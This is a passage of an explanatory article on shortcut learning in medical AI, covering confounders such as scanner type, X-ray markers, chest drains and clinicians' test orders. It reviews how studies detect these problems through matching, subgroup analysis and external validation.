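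Models still often perform worse on collections other than the one they were trained on. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several standard networks on each of four public collections and found that they scored well on images from the same collection but lower on external images. The clearest falls were in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects how many of the patients flagged by a model really have the finding. For networks trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, AUPRC fell by more than 0.5 on each of two American collections. However, AUPRC is hard to compare between collections because it depends on how common the finding is, even when a model ranks patients equally well.

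### Hip fractures after matching

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) examined what a neural network detects in hip X-rays. They used 23,557 images from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They suspected that a fracture model might rely on which patients get which scanner, or how urgently a doctor orders the image.

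Models could identify the scanner from the images with an AUROC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order "priority" with an AUROC of 0.79. They detected fracture with an AUROC of 0.78. A model given only the hospital's records of how it handled the patient, without the image, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve this result.

To check whether the fracture model used such information, the team kept the same 207 fracture images in the test set and varied the non-fracture images. It first chose these at random, then from patients increasingly similar to those with fractures. A model that detects broken bone should still separate the two groups.

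| Comparison images | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and falls | 0.67 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 128 of 204 |

The model flagged about three quarters of the fractures in every row. The rate at which it flagged healthy hips changed because, after matching, those hips came from patients who resembled the fracture patients in every recorded respect except the fracture. Matching on age and sex alone, which are often the only patient details in a public collection, would not have revealed the problem.

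The model may have relied on hospital variables because they were all it could detect, so the results do not show that it used the scanner instead of a visible fracture. The researchers shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels, extracted its features with a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced them to ten numbers that kept 68% of the variation. A thin fracture line might be lost in this process. They also used software to infer the labels from radiologists' notes.

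Badgeley and colleagues applied matching to an Australian hip-fracture model built by Gale and colleagues. The model first located the joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparisons. Matching therefore doesn't lower every model's performance, although the Australian data had fewer variables to match on and those variables were more weakly related to fracture.

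The study also shows how a shortcut can cause problems for a doctor even when it improves the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who adjusts the image model's estimate for the patient's age, symptoms and history, unaware that the model has already used some of this information. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, because some of the evidence was counted twice. A single model fitted to both sources together could allow for the overlap, and its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.86.

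### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were publicly available. Many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

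Networks trained on this dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish data, which they expected to be safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region and research team. These networks also did badly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives had come from one hospital and the positives from several, over different years.

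DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was that large networks might be especially prone to learning irrelevant details, but the gap did not shrink when the team tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on image features. The second was that the task might have changed, since X-rays published in journals probably show visible disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps normal lungs. The gap remained when the team relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

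The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left and right markers, the corners and the diaphragm. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only four raised the negative image's log odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's log odds more.

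Shoulders were higher in the positive images than in the negative images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. These edits show that the networks responded to the markers and to shoulder position in those images. However, a pasted patch can also produce an extreme response because it looks unlike anything in the training data.

The networks could learn genuine signs of COVID-19. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into positive ones, it made the lungs more opaque, which is what radiologists look for, but it also changed the markers and the borders. They conclude that genuine signs accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They inferred this from the drop in performance in Spain and from shortcuts that could still work there, and did not measure it directly.

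DeGrave said in a 2021 account by the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

Later work supported the suspicion about the data. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published models, including COVID-Net. All had AUROCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public collection, but much lower ones on other images. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to respond to a single property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. Either property could distinguish positive from negative images in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

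Better data also produced lower scores. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reported a model with an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the source of its training data and 0.79 to 0.82 on three external datasets. A model that scores about 0.8 across datasets is more useful than one that scores above 0.93 only on the collection it was trained on. Still, at the study's fixed threshold, the 2022 model detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases.

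Researchers now report external tests more often than they look for shortcuts directly. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, published in March 2026, tested a COVID-19 model on patients from a separate hospital. The paper acknowledges that the developers did not cover the markers, borders or areas outside the lungs to see whether the predictions changed.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

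Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so a drain in an image does not identify the hospital. Zech and colleagues warned that a network relying on drains for its diagnosis could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. The team then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of cases. The network's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

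They called such unlabelled groups hidden strata because an average score conceals differences in how well a model performs on them. Here the average hid poor performance on untreated lung collapses, which can be fatal, whereas treated ones are usually harmless.

The team also reported that 90% of positive predictions were correct in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. This comparison exaggerates the difference in detection because there were four times as many collapses with drains as without. If the same false alarms count against both groups, a network that detected both kinds of collapse equally well would have 90% correct with drains but about 69% without. The imbalance does not affect the AUROCs, but they could differ because collapses without drains may be smaller and harder to see.

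Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, whose performance held up after matching, detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. This gap could arise without a shortcut, because subtle fractures are harder to see. A lower score in a subgroup therefore shows where a model is weak, but explaining the weakness requires further evidence.

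*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined whether drains contribute to the performance gap between men and women that earlier studies had found in collapsed-lung models. The two sexes had drains at different rates in the data. The researchers trained and tested models on CheXpert, first with the natural distribution of drains and then with a balanced one. The gap was statistically significant with the natural distribution (p < 0.001) but not with the balanced one (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, though a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the gap disappeared.

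Subgroups are harder to find when nobody has labelled them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping the collapsed-lung images automatically by the network's internal values. Drains were present in 17% of the group with more errors and 84% of the group with fewer, so the method could have alerted someone to the drains. It found nothing comparable in X-rays of arms and legs. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such grouping can fail because networks learn to ignore nuisance differences between images, so those differences may be missing from the internal values even when they affect accuracy.

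Drains are also a known problem when choosing test data. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the NIH labels mark some images taken after treatment as positive. The researchers therefore repeated their main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

### Surgical ink and melanoma

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious moles misleads a commercial classifier. They compared images of 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign) without ink, with ink, and with the surroundings cropped away.

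| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign lesions called melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Differences between patients cannot explain this result, as they might at a new hospital, because the lesions were the same in each row. The effect was much clearer at the threshold for calling patients back for a biopsy than in the AUROC, which fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because the classifier still tended to give melanomas higher scores than inked benign moles.

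The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the images without ink, so cropping must have either removed something else that misled the classifier or made the lesion easier to assess by enlarging it. It is unclear which. The experiment also cannot show how the classifier came to associate ink with melanoma. That would require counting the inked lesions in its training data.

### Knee X-rays and beer

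In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose two outcomes that a knee X-ray should not reveal: whether the patient avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans. The more than 25,000 images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study that had also asked participants about their diet.

An ordinary 18-layer network predicted beer avoidance with an AUROC of 0.73 and bean avoidance with an AUROC of 0.63. Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network had an AUROC of about 0.73 for pneumonia within the NIH images. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an AUROC of 0.73 is clearly not enough to show that a network has found a medical sign.

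Hill and colleagues traced the diet predictions to confounding variables in the images and found that preprocessing alone could not remove the features responsible. Diet varies with sex, ethnic background and region, and X-rays contain information about all three. Networks can predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays, and a clinic's equipment leaves marks on the images that indicate where the patient lives.

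Some of this signal may be biological. Men and women have knees of different sizes, and if they also drink different amounts of beer, a network can predict beer avoidance from real anatomy. Even then, researchers who reported a "radiographic sign of beer avoidance" would be wrong, and they could make the same mistake with a more plausible outcome, such as future pain or dementia, without anyone noticing.

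### Predicting mutations from tumour slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of tumour under a microscope, usually after staining them. Treatment may also depend on biomarkers, such as particular mutations, which normally require a separate molecular test. Several groups have trained models to predict these biomarkers from the slide alone, which would be faster and cheaper than molecular testing.

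In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues, led from the University of Warwick, examined models that predict biomarkers from images of tumour tissue. They used samples from more than 8,000 patients with four types of cancer. The researchers suspected that the models were not isolating the biomarker they were meant to predict. Biomarkers often occur together, and they also vary with features such as the tumour's grade, a rating of how abnormal it looks, so a model can predict a mutation by recognising something else that tends to accompany it.

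Some colorectal tumours, for example, have microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. MSI often changes how the tissue looks, and mutations in the BRAF gene are more common in tumours that have it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours, 150 have MSI, and the mutation is present in 84 of those and in 36 of the other 850. A program that recognised only MSI would predict the mutation with an AUROC of 0.81 across the whole set, but its AUROC would be 0.50 among tumours with MSI and 0.50 among those without it.

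Dawood and colleagues therefore measured accuracy within such subgroups. Accuracy varied substantially with the status of related biomarkers and other tumour features, and fell in subgroups such as tumours with MSI. A doctor who already knows a tumour's MSI status would learn less from these models than the overall score suggests.

The subgroup results are ambiguous in the same way as those for chest drains. A mutation may change the tissue less when MSI has already altered it, so a model that detected only the mutation's own effects could also do worse in those cases. But the dependence between biomarkers in the training data is a specific reason to expect a shortcut. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, Fayyaz Minhas, one of the researchers, said the work was not meant to condemn AI in pathology, but that the tools should not replace molecular testing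 for now.

Collecting slides from more hospitals would not solve this problem. BRAF mutations accompany MSI because of how colorectal tumours develop, so the correlation will probably be present at other hospitals too.

### Grouping tissue by hospital

Differences between laboratories also affect pathology models. Many of these models now build on foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of tissue images that others then adapt to particular tasks. A foundation model converts each image into a list of numbers, and a smaller model makes the diagnosis from that list. If the list mostly reflects the laboratory's stain and scanner, the problem affects every diagnostic model that uses it.

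De Jong and colleagues first measured this in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). They compared ten public models and found that the medical centre was easier to predict from the numbers than the type of tissue or cancer. This shows only that the models encoded the centre. However, diagnostic models built on the numbers tended to confuse a cancer with other types of tissue from the same centre, which is evidence that they used the centre as well.

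Kömen and colleagues extended the work in PathoROB, a public test with three datasets. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its main score, the robustness index, looks at which images a model places close together. It counts neighbours that show the same kind of tissue from a different centre, and neighbours that show different tissue from the same centre:

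robustness index = same tissue, other centre / (same tissue, other centre + other tissue, same centre)

Scores range from 0, for a model that groups images purely by centre, to 1, for one that groups them purely by biology. A score below 0.5 means that the centre influences the grouping more than the biology does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in Kömen and colleagues' study scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Standardising the stain colours and then statistically correcting the numbers for each centre did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

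The index treats differences between centres as unrelated to biology. This is reasonable for stains and scanners, but a specialist cancer centre may receive more advanced tumours than a local hospital. If so, a model that groups the centre's images together may partly be detecting the patients' disease. The errors that de Jong and colleagues traced to images from the same centre are harder to explain this way.

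More recent results suggest that additional training can reduce the problem. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the average robustness index of every foundation model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores converging towards about 0.9. The models' ability to separate biological classes changed comparatively little. The lowest scores in the earlier comparison therefore describe those models as released and shouldn't be taken as a limit on the method.

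### Why a drop at a new hospital does not prove a shortcut

Suppose a model identifies pneumonia only by a shadow on the lung, as its developers intended. At its own hospital, 90% of patients with pneumonia have the shadow, and so do 10% of those without. The AUROC of a yes-or-no sign is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the model's AUROC is 0.90. A second hospital sees patients earlier, when only 60% of those with pneumonia have a visible shadow. The model's AUROC there is 0.75, even though it uses no shortcut.

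A blurrier scanner or a different definition of pneumonia can also make a model perform worse on new data. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether a difference in definition explained the drop in performance before attributing it to the data source, but many studies that report a drop do not test for this.

Performance may drop even when a model stays at the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was 0.76 on its original test patients and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution. The second group included patients from as late as January 2022, when the virus and patients' immunity had both changed. A shortcut might also have contributed, but we cannot tell from the drop alone.

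### Why a good external score does not rule one out

A shortcut fails at a new hospital only if the association behind it is different there. Suppose a program detects only chest drains, and drains appear in 80% of images with a collapsed lung and 5% of other images at both the training hospital and the new one. Its AUROC is 0.875 at both, so the external test shows no drop in performance. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, its AUROC is 0.50.

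DeGrave and colleagues found features that could behave in this way. In both of their datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray beam passed through the chest. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that recognises men will appear to detect COVID-19 in both. The external score may therefore still have been too high, even after the models had lost half of their performance.

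The choice of external hospital determines which shortcuts a test can find. Testing at a hospital with different scanners can reveal that a model relies on the scanner, but detecting reliance on drains requires untreated patients, who may be available at the original hospital.

### Comparing the four checks

External tests, matching, subgroup analysis and implausible outcomes each vary something different, so each can miss shortcuts that another would catch.

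| Check | What changes | Other explanations for a bad result | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External test | The source of the patients | Fainter disease, different labels or equipment | Associations that both sources share |
| Matching | The patients without the disease | An image too coarse to show the disease | Variables that nobody recorded |
| Subgroup analysis | Which patients count towards the score | Harder or fewer cases in the subgroup | Subgroups that nobody defined |
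| Implausible outcome | The label | A real but indirect biological link | Shortcuts specific to the intended label |

Subgroup analysis is often the easiest check to run. When Zech and colleagues scored the two training hospitals separately, the pooled result of 0.931 fell to 0.805 and 0.733, which was enough to show that it was misleading even without the Indiana images. Any developer who pools data from several hospitals can do the same. The check works less well for a feature that nobody recorded, and it becomes unreliable when a subgroup contains only a few patients with the disease.

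Matching can account for many variables at once. The hip-fracture model still scored 0.67 after matching on patient characteristics, and its score fell to chance only after matching on the hospital variables as well. Splitting the test set by every scanner, department and level of urgency would have left almost no patients in each group. However, matching gives a single score for an artificial population in which half of the patients have a fracture. It can show that a model depends on the matched variables, but not which of them matters most or how the model would perform in an actual clinic.

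Hill and colleagues' result shows how high a model can score on images without any relevant medical sign, and so how sceptical one should be of a similar score for a new and surprising claim. It doesn't show that any particular diagnostic model uses a shortcut, such as a model for arthritis using the clinic or the patient's sex. Training a model to predict an implausible outcome is most useful as a check when nobody knows whether the image contains the information needed for a diagnosis. It adds less for a broken hip, which a radiologist can point to.

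All four checks compare different patients or different labels, so something besides the suspected feature could also differ. The tests with inked moles and exchanged X-ray markers avoid this problem because they change the feature while keeping the patient the same.

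## Studies of hospital records as traces of clinicians' decisions

Researchers can cover a marker on an X-ray without altering the lungs, but clinicians' decisions are harder to separate from the rest of a hospital record, since much of the record exists only because someone decided to examine, test or treat the patient. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) call non-routine orders, prescriptions and referrals "clinician-initiated" data, as distinct from routine orders and physical measurements. If a doctor orders an extra blood test because she is worried, the order is clinician-initiated but the result is not. A model can predict well from such orders because they reflect what staff already suspect. The care that follows can also change the outcome that the model learns to predict. This is the usual explanation for the best-known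 case in the field, in which several models learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 variables that might predict death, including asthma. The main score was the death rate among patients whom a model predicted would survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients whom each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Over the range that the team examined, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so the scores gave no reason to distrust any one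 model.

One of the methods produced rules that a person could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that generates rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program then selects a set of these rules, with a heavier penalty for classing a patient who later dies as low-risk than for the opposite mistake. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% in the low-risk group. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died.

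The source for the asthma rule, which is not among the paper's examples, is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner found pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They attribute this to hospitals usually sending such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

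A triage system that relied on this pattern would have sent more patients with asthma home, without the care that may have kept such patients alive. Testing could not have revealed the danger, because the patients with asthma in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their data covered only people in hospital, so anyone using a model built on the data had to assume that low-risk inpatients would do just as well at home.

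The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team judged them too risky for a clinical trial, and no patient was sent home on the basis of their predictions. Caruana and colleagues say that the asthma problem itself was fixable, for example by removing the asthma variable or retraining the networks without asthma patients. The team worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and the women might have been sent home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could read the weight on asthma and change it.

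Because the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, Caruana and colleagues were certain that the networks had too. This is likely, but they report no test of it.

### How an additive model exposed the pattern

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a model that is easier to inspect than a neural network and at least as accurate as the other methods they tried. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

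log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that converts one variable into a number of points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables. The program learns each curve's shape from the data. A patient's risk is the sum of the points, so a doctor can see on one graph everything the model adds or subtracts for a single variable on its own. The pneumonia model had 46 single-variable graphs and 10 for pairs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees.

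The asthma graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. Suppose it subtracts 0.4 points (an invented figure) from the risk score. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% then has a predicted risk of 6.9%. An expert can delete the graph, which treats asthma as irrelevant and returns the estimate to 10%, or redraw it to add 0.4 points, which raises the estimate to 14.2%. Redrawing it relies on the expert's judgment of how dangerous asthma is, because the records contain no patients with asthma whom doctors sent home.

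The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before changing the graphs. Correcting only the asthma graph may not be enough, because a patient with asthma may also have a record of chronic lung disease, which would still lower their score. Removing the asthma variable and retraining might not help either, since the curves for correlated variables can change to take over some of its effect.

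A pattern visible in a model can have more than one explanation. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked healthy. However, Cooper and colleagues explain that the database used zero for both missing and normal values. The lower risk could therefore reflect either a doctor's decision not to test or a normal test result.

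### How far anyone tested the asthma explanation

Caruana and colleagues attribute the low death rate to intensive care, but they show no data on which patients received it or how those patients fared. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, is more tentative. When asked about the rule, the team's doctors thought it was "probably" a true pattern and that most such patients were "probably" admitted at once. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

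People with asthma may also appear to be at lower risk from pneumonia because they seek care sooner. If they arrive at an earlier stage of the illness, some of them may really be at lower risk when the doctor sees them, even without intensive care.

The pattern could also arise because the database contained only patients whom doctors had admitted. Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without it get pneumonia. In each group, half have a severe case with a 20% risk of death and half have a mild case with a 2% risk. Doctors admit everyone with a severe case. As a precaution, they also admit everyone with a mild case and asthma, but only one in five of those with a mild case and no asthma. The death rate among admitted patients is then 11% with asthma and 17% without, although asthma has no effect on anyone's risk and nobody gets special treatment. A model with a complete measure of severity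 would correct for this, but it is unclear whether the 46 variables captured severity completely enough.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how ill the patients were on arrival, where in the hospital they were treated, and what happened to similar patients at home. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their models on a second study that included outpatients. The pattern in the data is well supported, but the intensive-care explanation, though plausible, will remain unproven until someone makes such a comparison for asthma. The case against using the pattern for triage holds whichever explanation is right, because none of them shows that patients with asthma would be safe at home.

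### The timing of a test and its result

Unlike asthma, which is a fact about the patient, some entries in a record describe only what staff did. Researchers have measured how much can be learned from these entries alone.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the circumstances of the order predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test had a higher risk of death. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

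The white blood cell count shows how strong the effect can be. An abnormally low or high count can indicate an infection, a bone marrow disorder or leukaemia, so one would expect patients with normal counts to do better. The table compares normal counts taken in worrying circumstances with abnormal counts taken in ordinary ones.

| Normal count | Survived three years | Abnormal count | Survived three years (low count / high count) |
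|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Doctors rarely test healthy people at four in the morning, or repeat a test within a day unless something worries them. Most early-morning tests are of patients who are already in hospital, but adjusting for the setting removed only part of the association with the hour of the test.

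Agniel and colleagues then fitted models to pairs of consecutive tests of the same kind, which was possible for 210 of the 272 tests. For 174 of these, the results, the timing or both improved on survival predictions from age, sex and race, and timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 (68%). The best single predictor was most often the interval between the two tests (76 of the 210), followed by the test result (56) and the hour of the day (47). For readmission within 30 days, timing was a better predictor than the results for 56 of 70 tests.

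The researchers compared one kind of test at a time, in deliberately simple models, so these figures are not evidence that timing would outperform a full set of laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses. Some of the effect of the hour may also be biological, because the blood levels of certain substances vary over the day. Still, any program that receives a raw record with its timestamps has access to this information.

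Deleting the timestamps would still leave a trace in whether each value is present or missing. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, predicted bloodstream infections from 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. They compared several ways of filling in missing measurements with a method that adds a flag wherever a measurement is missing. The flags gave the best AUROC of any single method, up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling each gap with a typical value. The gain was small, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may not last, because patterns of missing data shift over time.

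Filling in missing values does not necessarily hide which values were measured, either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes training a separate network to estimate missing laboratory values, but acknowledges that the prediction model could still partly recover which values staff had measured. Excluding patients with sparse records creates a different problem. Rusanov and colleagues point out that sicker patients have fuller records, so a researcher who keeps only well-documented patients will end up with a sicker sample.

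### Predicting from the first day's bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues examined how well a model could perform with almost nothing but traces of care. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data list what staff did and used, but include no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. For example, the first day's bill for one heart-attack patient includes an electrocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring. Even without the test results, these entries together make it fairly clear what the doctors thought was wrong.

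The researchers trained a neural network on the charges from the first calendar day and basic facts about the patient and the admission. They compared its AUROCs with those another team had published for models using the full electronic record.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full-record benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

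Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues say that they could not directly compare their billing network with the benchmark models. The benchmark models had a full 24 hours of data, while the charges stopped at midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour. The order of charges within the day was also unreliable, because the data supplier had removed identifying details. The benchmark covered 216,221 patients, and its developers tuned their models to two hospitals and used over 200,000 hours of processor time to design them. The billing network had to work for all 973 hospitals and took less than a day to train.

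These differences all put the billing network at a disadvantage, but others could have helped it. A national database may contain a wider mix of very low-risk and very ill patients, who are easier to rank, much as pooling data from two hospitals raised the scores in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study. The gap between the columns also does not show how much physiological measurements add, because the full records also contain orders and doctors' notes.

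Doctors' suspicions do not account for the whole score of 0.89. Simpler models that used only patient characteristics and details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency, achieved most of the performance of the full-record benchmarks. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also could not tell which charges reflected a judgment about the patient and which were routine for everyone. Their study shows that a model can predict these outcomes well without any measurements of the patient's body, but not that the benchmark models worked in the same way.

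For further evidence, the researchers trained a network only on heart-attack patients. It predicted those patients' outcomes better than the network trained on all patients. One interpretation is that the same test order means different things in different patients. A troponin test suggests that the clinician has a new suspicion when the patient has a fever, but it is standard care for a known heart attack. One would expect the same result if heart-attack patients simply had their own risk factors, so it supports this interpretation only weakly.

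A doctor who suspects a dangerous condition may order a test and rule the condition out when the result is normal. A model that responds to the order still reports a high risk. She may then order more tests to find the reason for the high score, although it reflects only her own earlier suspicion. Those extra tests also make the new records different from the ones used to train the model. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a baseline that a model should exceed before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients.

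### Leakage and dependence on clinical judgment

The usual remedy for leakage would not help here, even though all of this resembles leakage. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article without new data, separates two problems.

Leakage concerns the clock, as when a model of a patient's first night receives her discharge codes. Developers can prevent this by reconstructing the record exactly as it stood at the time of the prediction. (The pneumonia data had a mild version of the problem. The models were meant to help doctors decide whom to admit, but the inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital.)

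A model can depend on clinicians' judgment even when every timestamp is correct. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 am and orders an unplanned test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. By 2:10 the order is in the record, so a model may legitimately use it. But if the model's warning relies on that order, a hospital can't use it to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis.

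A model that relies on doctors' test orders can appear accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate. Doctors suspect trouble in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900, and they order a lactate test only for the patients they suspect. A model that checks only whether the test was ordered has an AUROC of 0.85. Before the doctors place their orders, the model cannot distinguish between patients, so its AUROC is 0.50.

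Yang and colleagues put this in terms of information. Let Y be the outcome, A the traces of staff actions, V the model's other inputs, B the clinician's existing judgment and S the model's output. It is possible that

I(Y; A | V) > 0 and I(Y; S | V, B) = 0

The first expression means that adding the orders to the other inputs improves the prediction. The second means that the output adds nothing for someone who already has those inputs and the clinician's judgment. This result holds only if the orders carry no information about the outcome beyond B and V, which is not the case if, for instance, the ordered treatment itself changes the outcome.

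Measuring how early an alarm sounds can also hide the problem. If the doctor gives the order at 2:00, the alarm sounds at 2:10, and the hospital records sepsis at 8:00, the model seems to warn of sepsis almost six hours early, even though the alarm came ten minutes after the order.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a recognition proxy in advance, such as the first note of suspicion or the first relevant order, and scoring only the predictions made before it. Other researchers have applied a similar cut-off to the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial alarm. But a doctor may be worried for some time before writing anything down, and an order that follows a routine screening rule may not reflect any worry. Cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients and outcomes remain in the test, so the drop in AUROC does not measure how much of the score came from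 clinical judgment.

A model that relies on clinicians' orders has the least information before staff notice a problem, which is when a warning would be most valuable. Yang and colleagues support this point by citing *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023), a paper on sepsis detection by Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, who call the problem an "awareness deadlock" in their subtitle.

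### Why deleting the orders is not enough

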